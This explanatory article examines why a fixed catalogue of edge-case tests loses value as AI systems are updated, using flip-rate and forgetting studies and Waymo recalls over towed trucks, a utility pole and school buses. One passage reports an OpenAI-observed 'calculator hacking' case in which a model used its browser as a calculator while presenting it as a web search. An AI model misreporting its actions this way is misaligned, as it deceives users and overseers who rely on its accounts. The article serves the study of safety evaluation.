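# Why adaptive learning systems make a fixed edge-case catalogue go stale

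## What is an edge-case catalogue, and what does passing it show?

An edge case is an unusual input or situation on which a system fails or is likely to fail. One example is a pickup truck rolling backwards behind a tow truck, which a self-driving car might misjudge. Another is a request that a chatbot was trained to refuse but answers because it is oddly worded. Developers collect these cases in an edge-case catalogue, along with the behaviour they require in each. They correct the system and test it on the whole catalogue again before they release a new version. A catalogue is fixed if nobody revises it.

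Developers treat a pass on the catalogue as evidence of safety, and it is some evidence about the version they tested. But many AI systems keep changing after the test. Some store notes from one conversation and read them in the next, and others are trained again on new data. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes after release, whether through its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its stored memory or skills, or its context (the text it is given when it answers). Any such change, from one stored memory to a full retraining, is an update. After enough updates, a catalogue that once covered the system's weak points well may cover them badly, even if the system still passes every case.

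### Software tests, driving scenes and prompts

Software engineers call their version a regression suite, a set of tests they rerun after each update to check that earlier behaviour has survived. The developers of SQLite, a database engine, do not count a bug as fixed until they have added tests that would expose it, and over the years this rule has given them thousands of tests. One of their four main collections holds 51,445 distinct cases, and all four must run successfully before each release. A pass is strong evidence about the release because the developers ship the same code they tested, and the tests drive every branch in the core library both ways. A neural network has no comparable list of branches to test. Even for SQLite, an automated service that feeds the program malformed inputs no longer finds old bugs but still finds occasional problems in newly written code.

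Self-driving car companies keep databases of driving scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo builds its database from earlier tests, human crash data, the system's capabilities and the conditions in which the cars will operate. Engineers then compare the database with national crash databases to confirm that its scenarios cover all known crash modes. When the cars move into new conditions, engineers build the new database starting from the old scenarios.

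Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller research counterpart in *ContinualDrive*, with 64 twenty-second scenes taken from recorded real driving and replayed in simulation. They tested a planner, the component that chooses the car's path. The planner passes a scene if it causes no collision, stays on the drivable surface, keeps to the right direction, and makes a minimum amount of progress, since a parked car could otherwise pass many scenes.

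For language models, the cases are prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports results on conversations that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly. It also covers a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse) and regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent average traffic, so a score of 90% would not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong.

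Half the prompts in the jailbreak set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. A refusal on those prompts is better evidence of general resistance than a refusal on the rest, because the model may have practised against the attacker that wrote the rest.

### One case, from the road to the retest

On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a Waymo robotaxi struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle, with part of the pickup sticking out into the robotaxi's lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi struck the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software misjudged where the pickup would go next in both cases because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions.

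Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, narrows the conditions further. The towed vehicle's rearmost axle had to have a significant steering angle, and the vehicle had to stay at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo developed and evaluated an expedited fix, began installing it on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024.

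As a catalogue case, this event would become a simulated scene with a pickup towed at that angle, and the required behaviour would be to stay clear of it. If the new software passes, the developer learns that this version avoided this truck in this simulation. Whether it would also avoid a truck towed at a different angle, or a swinging trailer, depends on how far the fix generalises, which engineers can probe by varying the scene. Concluding that next year's software will avoid the same truck means assuming that no update in between has disturbed how the software predicts towed vehicles. Instead of assuming this, Waymo repeats its readiness analysis, which has twelve acceptance criteria, before it deploys safety-relevant software updates, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

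A second Waymo case shows that a failure can depend on a narrow combination of conditions, including some outside the software. In May 2024 a robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driveable surface; the perception system gave it a low damage score; it lay in the car's intended path; and nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided anyway. The software could therefore have passed for years on a test scene that lacked any one of these conditions.

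Waymo repaired both the software and the map, so a retest is informative only if it runs the two together. A later edit to the map could in principle bring the weakness back even if the software doesn't change.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, turns the same sequence into a general procedure for robots. In its loop, developers log what happens in use, identify a gap, collect data on it, update the system offline, validate the result and release it through a gate. The survey calls for version control and regression testing wherever learning changes a model's parameters.

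### What a system can learn through

Safety testing was developed for systems that don't change. Fazl Barez (2026), writing for a University of Oxford research group on AI governance, describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Freezing the system lets an evaluator's report apply to the product that people use. Strictly speaking, a frozen system responds to a given input with the same distribution of outputs at all times and for all users.

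In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) distinguish frozen systems from three levels of learning after release. The levels differ in which part of the system changes.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that treats every query independently |
| In-context | The record of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that adjusts to what the user wrote earlier |
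| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; saved skills of a software agent |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the architecture of an agent | Across sessions | A coding assistant that retrains on users' corrections |

One system can combine several levels, and learning can run separately for each user or centrally for all of them. If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each of a million users, it soon has a million different states, and running a catalogue on the released version tests only their common starting point. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that testing after every step of learning would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose systems of this kind, so they propose testing how a system is likely to change as well as how it behaves now.

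Barez, by contrast, does not count memory or document retrieval as continual learning, since the weights stay the same. The reason for the distinction is that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to treat the two differently when making repairs. But a stored note can still make a test result out of date if it leads an assistant to comply with a request that it refused during testing, however easy the note is to delete.

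Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new releases by the developer and one-off fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) because neither is continuous and autonomous. For a catalogue, the distinction matters little. A new release also means the system has changed since it was tested, so it counts as an update here, alongside the three levels in the table. However, the developer can rerun the tests before shipping a release, whereas nobody has that chance when an assistant writes a memory in the middle of a user's session.

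### The state of the system and its failures

Following Pacchiardi and colleagues, let z_t be the system's state at time t, meaning everything through which past experience affects its present behaviour, including its weights, its stored memories and the earlier turns of the conversation. The output y to an input x is a random draw from the distribution p(y | z_t, x). In a frozen system z_t never changes, so the distribution depends only on x.

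A test at time s samples from p(y | z_s, x). A user at some later time t gets a sample from p(y | z_t, x). The test result carries over only if z_t behaves like z_s on x. The two states need not be identical. For example, an update that teaches a driving system about a new kind of traffic light may leave its handling of towed trucks unchanged, but someone has to show this or test for it.

Let A(x) be the set of acceptable outputs to x, and let q_t(x) be the probability that the system in state z_t produces an output outside that set. The failure set F_t contains every input for which q_t(x) is higher than some tolerated rate ε. The catalogue C is a finite list of inputs, each with its A(x). If the system handles every listed case acceptably, C and F_t have no inputs in common. Safety means that F_t as a whole is small, and that the inputs in it are rare in use or lead to little harm. Inferring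 safety from a passed catalogue depends on coverage, the share of the important behaviour that the catalogue's tests represent.

Even the narrower claim needs care, because outputs are random. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single run and about a 60% chance of passing ten independent runs in a row.

### How a fixed catalogue goes stale

After the developer fixes a case and x leaves the failure set, a later update can put x back, which reopens the case. This is a special form of the negative flip, an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

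Li and colleagues counted negative flips directly. One of their planners, PlanTF, passed 32 of 56 scenes from the types of driving it was about to train on. They then updated all its weights on seven groups of driving logs in turn. The updated planner failed 19 of the 32 scenes it had passed and passed only 4 of those it had failed. Nobody had repaired those 19 scenes individually, so they are not strictly reopened cases, and the researchers simulated the updates on a planner they had trained themselves. Still, a developer who relied on the first result would have been wrong about more than half the passes. The method of updating made a great difference. A second planner, updated by training only small add-on modules and rehearsing stored samples from earlier groups, lost one scene and gained two.

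A case can also become uninformative about the current system. A pass is evidence only to the extent that a worse system would have been more likely to fail. Once every version passes, good or bad, a pass is no longer evidence that the current one is good. OpenAI reached this point with its standard set of requests for disallowed content. Recent models scored close to perfectly, the company found that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes in safety, and it announced plans to stop publishing the results.

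Unlisted failures are members of F_t that no case in C represents. Some were there from the start, and an update can add others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. People write tests for harms they have thought of, and nobody had thought of this one. Waymo (2026) says of driving, "It's impossible to find every edge case on the road".

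Rerunning the catalogue after each update solves only part of this problem. It will catch a fixed failure that returns, provided the test repeats the original conditions and runs enough times to account for chance. But uninformative cases will keep passing, and failures missing from the catalogue will go untested. A developer therefore can't tell from a perfect score alone whether the system is sound or the catalogue is stale.

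### Changes in the system, the world and the standard

Old test results can stop being valid for reasons unrelated to learning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, holds that a claim of trustworthiness applies only to a particular system configuration, set of tasks and environment. It lists changes that can invalidate such a claim, including fine-tuning, online adaptation, a recalibrated sensor, new users and new policies on what the machine may do.

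In the notation above, learning changes z_t, and with it the outputs. A change in the world alters which inputs arrive and how often. In its work on simulated deployment, OpenAI warns that past conversations may be a poor guide to future ones after a major product change, a world event or a seasonal shift, and that would hold for a frozen model too. A change in the standard alters A(x), so the same output can become acceptable or unacceptable. For example, OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes to be under 18, and an answer that passes under the adult rules can fail under the stricter ones.

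To isolate change in the system, which is the subject here, a developer has to hold the other two constant by running the old and new versions on the same cases with the same graders. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes earlier models' scores for comparison, and warns against comparing its scores directly with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have since changed. The separation is never perfect in an adaptive system, because the system learns from the inputs it receives. A change in what people ask of it this month can therefore change z_t by the next.

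## Why do failures that were fixed come back?

In ordinary software, a bug fix changes particular lines of code and usually lasts until somebody edits those lines or something they depend on. Fixing a neural network by training it shifts many weights slightly until the listed case passes, and those same weights also produce the answers to every other input. The next update shifts them again, possibly for reasons unrelated to the old case. Whether the fix survives depends on what the new training contains, how far it moves the weights, and to some extent chance.

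### One set of weights for every input

Suppose a developer has fixed a case x. Its margin m(x) is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The case passes as long as m(x) is positive.

The developer then trains the model on something else. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights by −ηg. Here g is the direction in which the error on the new data grows fastest, and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the margin of the old case changes by

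−η ∇m(x) · g

where ∇m(x) is the direction in which the old case's margin grows fastest. If the two directions are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the old case hardly moves. If they point in opposite directions, the new training happens to strengthen the old fix. If they point the same way, each step that reduces the new error also wears down the old margin. Nothing in the calculation protects the old case, because it isn't part of the new data. Once the accumulated decline exceeds m(x), the case reopens.

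A fix is fragile when the corrected case passes by only a small margin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) makes this point about image classifiers, where a slight shift in the boundary between two classes can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A developer who trains only until the listed case passes may leave it just inside the boundary.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) shows in a small experiment that training a model on some inputs can change its answers to others. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on part of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in which every term has an identifier. The model could already give the right identifier for 43 terms, but during fine-tuning it began to give a wrong one for 24 of them. This was 90% less likely to happen to terms in the training set than to terms left out.

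This suggests that a developer can protect a listed case by including it in the training data for each update, though this doesn't protect similar cases that nobody listed. The experiment probably overstates the danger for behaviour that follows a general rule, because it used arbitrary identifiers, which a model cannot reconstruct once it has lost them.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned one task after another.

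*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) shows how quickly a model can lose what it has learned. The researchers trained a model on facts about one set of individuals and then fine-tuned it on a new set. Its performance on the first set collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the second. The collapse was worse with more new individuals. Replay, which mixes some of the old examples into the new data, softened the collapse and helped the model recover. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original individuals caused no such collapse, so the cause was the new individuals rather than further training itself.

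In this experiment, the losses came early in the update and the gains came late, so anyone who updates a system often can't assume that short updates are safe.

### Negative flips and the average that hides them

Most updates don't wipe out an ability. They break a few cases, repair others and leave the average looking better. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed a measure for this. Their negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The positive flip rate is the share that went the other way. Cases on which both versions are right, or both wrong, leave the average alone, so

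change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

An update that fixes 10% of the cases in a general test and breaks another 4% raises accuracy by six points. But if the old version passed every case in the catalogue, the update has nothing to fix there, and any result that changes is a new failure. An update can therefore raise a system's accuracy on general tests while lowering it on the catalogue.

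Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced one network, ResNet-18, with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%. But 4.89% of the images flipped from right to wrong (the negative flip rate), which is about one new mistake for every two corrected. In a different test, the old network was trained on 500 classes and the new one on all 1,000. On images from the original 500 classes, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65% and the negative flip rate was 8.05%. Starting the new network from the old one's weights did not prevent flips.

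Those networks are now history, but the pattern persists in language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model always choose its most probable next token, so that random sampling could not produce a flip. They also divided by a different number, the cases that the old version got right, which suits a catalogue better. (If the old version passed every case, the two rates are the same.)

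From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 3.1 points, but the new model failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that the old one had solved. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the new model failed 40 of the 296 tasks that the old one had solved. The worst result came from an update of the Mistral model on harder mathematics problems, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

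These models are small by current standards, and the rates vary too much between tasks for any single figure to apply to another system. The results still show that a higher average score is not evidence that a model can handle the cases it used to get right.

### Randomness in training

Retraining a model can change individual answers even if the data stay the same. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs produce different models. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If gains and losses split evenly, as the researchers assumed, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

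They also trained the smaller ResNet-18 twice. The error rates were almost the same, at 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the images flipped from right to wrong. If the two networks had made their mistakes independently, about 21% (0.6976 × 0.3029) would have flipped. Networks trained on the same data therefore share many of their mistakes, but far from all.

This effect occurs in simple models as well as deep networks. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) found it in logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. They trained pairs of models on the same 6,000 credit records, changing only the random seed, and repeated this 25 times. Both models in a pair had an average accuracy of 70.5%, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct answers wrong.

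Different pairs broke different records. As the researchers added pairs, the number of records that had flipped at least once climbed steeply and then levelled off at about 800, or 40.5% of the test set. Any one retraining broke only about 4% of the test set, roughly a tenth of the records that proved vulnerable. A developer who repairs only the cases that broke this time will probably see other vulnerable cases break next time.

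Chance affects a fix most when the developer retrains the model from scratch. Srivastava and colleagues found that starting from the old weights instead consistently improved both accuracy and agreement with the old model. New errors still appeared in their later experiments, which used larger and noisier data.

### Components that depend on one another's errors

A fix can also fail when nobody has changed the component that contains it. In many AI systems, one component uses another's output, and engineers tune the later component to the earlier one's usual output, including its mistakes. Changing the earlier component can then break a fix in the later one. Waymo's fix for the utility-pole collision similarly depends on two components, new software and a new map.

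Srivastava and colleagues simulated such a chain using a system that catches fraudulent receipts. A character-recognition model reads the receipt, and a second component looks for known fake company names, such as "Nlke" with a lower-case L or "G00gle" with zeros. The engineers then retrain the character model on five times as much data, in which a quarter of the labels for certain look-alike characters are swapped. Average accuracy rises from 64% to 77%, which most teams would take as a reason to release the new version.

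But accuracy on the digit 0 falls from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case L from 77% to 17%. Accuracy on the capital Z falls from 79% to 21%, although nobody had swapped its labels. The researchers estimated the chance of misreading a name as one minus the product of the accuracies of its characters. For "Nlke" the estimate rises from 55% to 86.4%, and for "ZUP", a fake "7UP", from 49% to 84.6%. These are calculations from a deliberately corrupted dataset, not observed frauds, but they show how the fraud team's unchanged catalogue of fake names could fail because of an update that another team considered a success.

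In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) studied a more current chain, in which a retriever finds passages and a language model uses them to answer a question. They replaced BM25, an older keyword-matching method, with three neural retrievers. One of these, E5, raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452. It found a relevant passage for 1,422 questions where BM25 had not, but missed 63 where BM25 had found one. Across 45 combinations of retriever, question set and number of passages, every change produced a net gain but also caused some new failures.

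They then checked whether these losses changed the final answer, using the same language model throughout. Only 15% to 21% of the broken retrievals turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the model had already been answering most of the other questions wrongly with the old passages. But of the 79 affected questions it had answered correctly before, it now got 76 wrong. This second figure is more relevant to a catalogue of fixed failures, which by definition contains cases the whole system now gets right. It comes from one model and one set of questions, so the exact proportion may not hold elsewhere.

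The table puts these updates on a common scale, as the share of the old version's successes that the new version lost.

| Update | Change in average, in points | Old successes lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, new random seed | about 0 | 5.5% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, trained again | −0.05 | 9.2% | Yan and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | +4.4 | 7.0% | Yan and colleagues |
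| Character recognition, more but noisier data | +13 | 11% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Keyword retriever to E5, top ten passages | +39 | 3.9% | Irankhah and Arif |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, school mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, short programs | +2.8 | 13.5% | Sheng and Lu |

The size of the average gain is a poor predictor of the losses. The largest gain in the table came with one of the smallest losses, while one network lost about a tenth of its successes after retraining that produced no average gain. Training methods that penalise negative flips can reduce these losses, but usually with some sacrifice of other goals.

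### How much do language models forget?

The largest of these studies, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), examined the training that developers give a language model after pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. It compared models before and after this later training in almost 30 combinations of model and method, using 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subjects.

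They scored each question 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 if not. A change from 1 to 0 counts as forgetting, and a change from 0 to 1 counts as backward transfer, meaning that later training improved an earlier ability. They counted the two separately because gaining one piece of knowledge, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for losing another.

Multiple-choice questions complicate the count, because a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes guess it. A lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards look just like forgetting. The researchers therefore estimated how many flips guessing alone would produce. Assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among k options. Wrong guesses then outnumber lucky ones by k − 1 to 1. If accuracy is a, the share of lucky guesses is

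(1 − a) / (k − 1).

For a flip to come from chance alone, the model must guess luckily before training and be wrong after it. Treating these two events as independent gives

F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1).

The researchers subtracted this from the observed rate of 1-to-0 changes and set any negative result to zero. The formula for chance gains is the same, so the correction doesn't affect the change in average accuracy except when a negative result is set to zero.

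In a made-up example, accuracy on four-option questions rises from 70% to 76%, with 9% of answers going from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 2.4% (0.30 × 0.24 / 3) in each direction. Subtracting this gives a corrected forgetting of 6.6% and a corrected backward transfer of 12.6%, which still differ by six points.

The next table gives the corrected totals that Harmon and colleagues found, as shares of all questions.

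| Training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model, leaving out one outlier | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
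| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The researchers call most of these levels low to moderate, and conclude that common post-training causes far less forgetting than earlier work on continual learning suggested. Much of that work trained models on a sequence of separate tasks, whereas commercial pipelines often mix many kinds of data. Their own results fit this explanation, since models trained on a broad mix tended to forget less than models trained mainly on code or mathematics. The worst result, 28.8%, came from OpenMath2. Larger models also usually forgot less. With one small reasoning dataset, forgetting fell from 7.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model to 3.9% in a 32-billion-parameter one. But the researchers found no single factor that explained the wide range in the last row, and they ask for better-controlled studies.

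"Low to moderate" is a comparison with other research, and the owner of a catalogue might describe the forgetting differently. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot the answers to 8.2% of all questions. The researchers estimate that it had truly known the answers to only 58.6% beforehand, so it lost about one in seven of the answers it had. Averages can hide this loss. When the same base model was trained further on code, it forgot 7.6% of the questions and gained 6.2%, so comparing its average scores before and after would have shown only a small decline.

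The study probably overstates forgetting, because the models' answers were partly random and the correction for guessing doesn't remove all of that noise. INTELLECT-2, which the researchers suspect had barely changed in training, still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Noise of about one point would explain both figures.

A model may also still have the information but no longer give it in the expected form. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, and others answered with a number when the question asked for a letter. A better prompt might be enough to repair this. Whether the model lost the information matters less for the test result, because a user who gets a program instead of an answer has still experienced a failure.

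The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the low totals can't settle whether a trained refusal would last equally well.

### Are rare cases forgotten more than common ones?

Catalogue cases are unusual by definition. If training degrades rare behaviour faster than common behaviour, an average flip rate will understate the risk that fixed catalogue cases will fail again.

A fixed failure may come back because later training on unrelated material undoes the fix. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes how a model keeps common knowledge because similar examples recur and push the weights in the same direction each time, whereas a rare fact appears once and the unrelated batches that follow push the weights elsewhere. When specific knowledge was stored in separate groups of weights that trained only on similar material, it survived, and performance on tests of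 specific knowledge kept improving with more training. This supports the explanation, but the experiment covered pretraining, not updates to a finished system.

The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training on human feedback can push a model towards generic answers that leave out rare details. It also notes that a model can fail to give a rare fact it has not forgotten, because common text-generation settings discard the least probable next words, and the right word may be among them.

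Few studies measure the effect of rarity directly. Several sort cases by difficulty or uncertainty, which is not the same thing. In the credit experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, records that flipped between two models were also records that a single model had repeatedly learned and lost during training. They averaged 1.5 to 1.8 such losses each, compared with about 0.5 for records that both models got right. Irankhah and Arif found that a question was more likely to break if the old retriever had barely found the relevant passage. On a set of financial questions, one new retriever lost 3.6% of those whose passage had ranked first and 20% of those whose passage had ranked sixth to tenth. The difference was much smaller on encyclopedia questions.

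Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence in an answer predicted that the answer would break after an update. They used a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on a multiple-choice test, from 0.44 to 0.64 on one set of programming tasks, and from 0.48 to 0.70 on another. Low confidence was therefore a weaker and less consistent warning in programming, and for some updates it was no better than chance.

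None of these studies compares how often rare and common cases break after an update, so the idea that rare cases are forgotten more is a reasonable guess without good evidence. The evidence on narrow margins gives a somewhat firmer reason for caution, because a catalogue consists of cases the system once got wrong, and the fixes may have left many of them only barely correct.

### An illustration with 200 fixed cases

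Small failure rates add up over many updates. In a hypothetical example, a developer starts with a catalogue of 200 fixed cases and makes no further repairs. At each update, we assume that a working case fails with probability 0.01 and a failing case recovers with probability 0.05.

If p_t is the expected share of cases that fail after t updates, then

p_(t+1) = 0.95 p_t + 0.01 (1 − p_t) = 0.01 + 0.94 p_t.

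Starting from p_0 = 0, the solution is

p_t = (1 − 0.94^t) / 6.

The developer can expect 2 failures after one update, about 9 after five, 15 after ten and 24 after twenty, with the number levelling off at 33. The first update has only a 13% chance (0.99^200) of leaving all 200 cases intact.

At the plateau, the score holds steady at about 83%, but the set of cases that pass keeps changing. Each update breaks between one and two working cases on average and restores as many failing ones, so the changes don't show up in the score.

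The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If working cases failed with probability 0.05, close to the rate Srivastava and colleagues saw when they changed only the random seed, about 88 of the 200 would be failing after twenty updates. At the original rate, a developer who reran the catalogue after every update and repaired whatever had broken would find only about 2 failures each time, provided the repairs broke nothing else.

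The expected number is the same whether or not the cases fail independently, but the spread differs. With independent failures, the count after twenty updates would usually fall between about 15 and 33. If many of the cases test the same skill, such as stopping for a school bus, the catalogue may pass after many updates in a row until one update breaks the whole group.

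## How did an update make robotaxis pass stopped school buses?

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. That December, the company recalled the software on 3,067 cars and traced the fault to an August release that had changed a different part of the system from the one that failed.

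### An old feature and a new prediction method

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is in such a vehicle's way, the car moves on, which makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out.

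By Waymo's account, the feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until the August 20, 2025 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus. The old feature then worked as usual and made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

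Waymo did not report what the new method predicted about these buses. Perhaps it more often expected a stopped bus to pull away soon. Either way, the components depended on each other much as they did in the simulated fraud detector. Engineers could have tested the new predictions alone and found them better on average. A review of the priority-vehicle feature would have found no changes. To catch the fault, they needed to run the whole system on a stopped school bus and continue the test long enough for the car to set off again. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault.

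After the repair, staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out takes priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo doesn't mention undoing the new prediction method in its description of the repair. If the predictions stayed as they were, the software may still make the same misjudgement, but the repair removed one of its harmful consequences.

If Waymo's account is right, these encounters were negative flips. It is unclear whether they were also reopened cases, because Waymo didn't report having fixed an earlier school-bus failure. It also didn't report which school-bus tests the August release had passed. Its tests may have included no such scene, or the simulated bus may not have triggered the faulty prediction.

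In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks how a new failure of this kind could have got through validation. He adds that if the behaviour was new, Waymo had driven its many earlier safe miles with different software, so those miles did not predict how this version would behave around school buses.

Waymo's cars receive their software in numbered or dated releases, and nothing in the recall report suggests that they learn on the road. Waymo didn't specify whether the new prediction method came from retraining a neural network or rewriting code. The case is therefore evidence of how a software release can affect whether an old test result still holds, but it can't show how a continuously learning car would behave.

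### Eight weeks to a fix

The first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on September 22, after the company broadly deployed the release in mid-September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the event, which did not lead to a citation.

In October, engineers investigated why cars were more often passing buses with their stop arms out, and found the cause. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix rather than wait for the next regular release. After what Waymo called successful validation, it installed the new software in stages between November 5 and November 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, dated from September 25 to November 14, and of no collisions.

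Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the repair of the last car. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA. The regulator had opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report of an incident in Atlanta, and it thought similar incidents had likely happened already.

### Violations after the fix

On November 5, the day the rollout began, Waymo told the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in a letter that software updates were in place to solve the problem. The district replied on November 20 with a letter headed *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district had documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still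 in the road.

Those five passes are weak evidence against the fix, since some of the cars may not have received it yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours. Waymo declined and said its recent fixes were sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Later violations are harder to explain by a slow rollout. A Reuters report preserved by the AI Incident Database describes one on December 1, two weeks after Waymo had updated its last affected car. Early that month, the district provided a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and the two sides tested two Waymo cars there for four hours. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, gave no results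 from the test but said that Waymo had "another two or three violations" afterwards. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

### The event of January 12, 2026

In one of the January violations, the car stopped correctly but then passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but can't enforce them, described the violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

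At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a person who advises the cars. A fourth car passed. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind.

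The November repair addressed cars that started moving because their software calculated that they were blocking the bus. In this incident, the car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. On these preliminary facts, the car would have broken the law even if the repair worked as intended. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which may involve more than the wrong answer. One question is why the software needed a person's input when the bus's red lights were flashing in daylight.

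A catalogue would require the car to stay stopped until the bus turns off its signals in both the September and January events. The car can therefore fail the same entry again for a different reason. A simulation would miss the January failure if it left out the remote assistant or if the simulated assistant always answered correctly. To test for that failure, the developer has to feed the car a wrong "No", after first deciding whether the car should obey such an answer when its own cameras show flashing lights.

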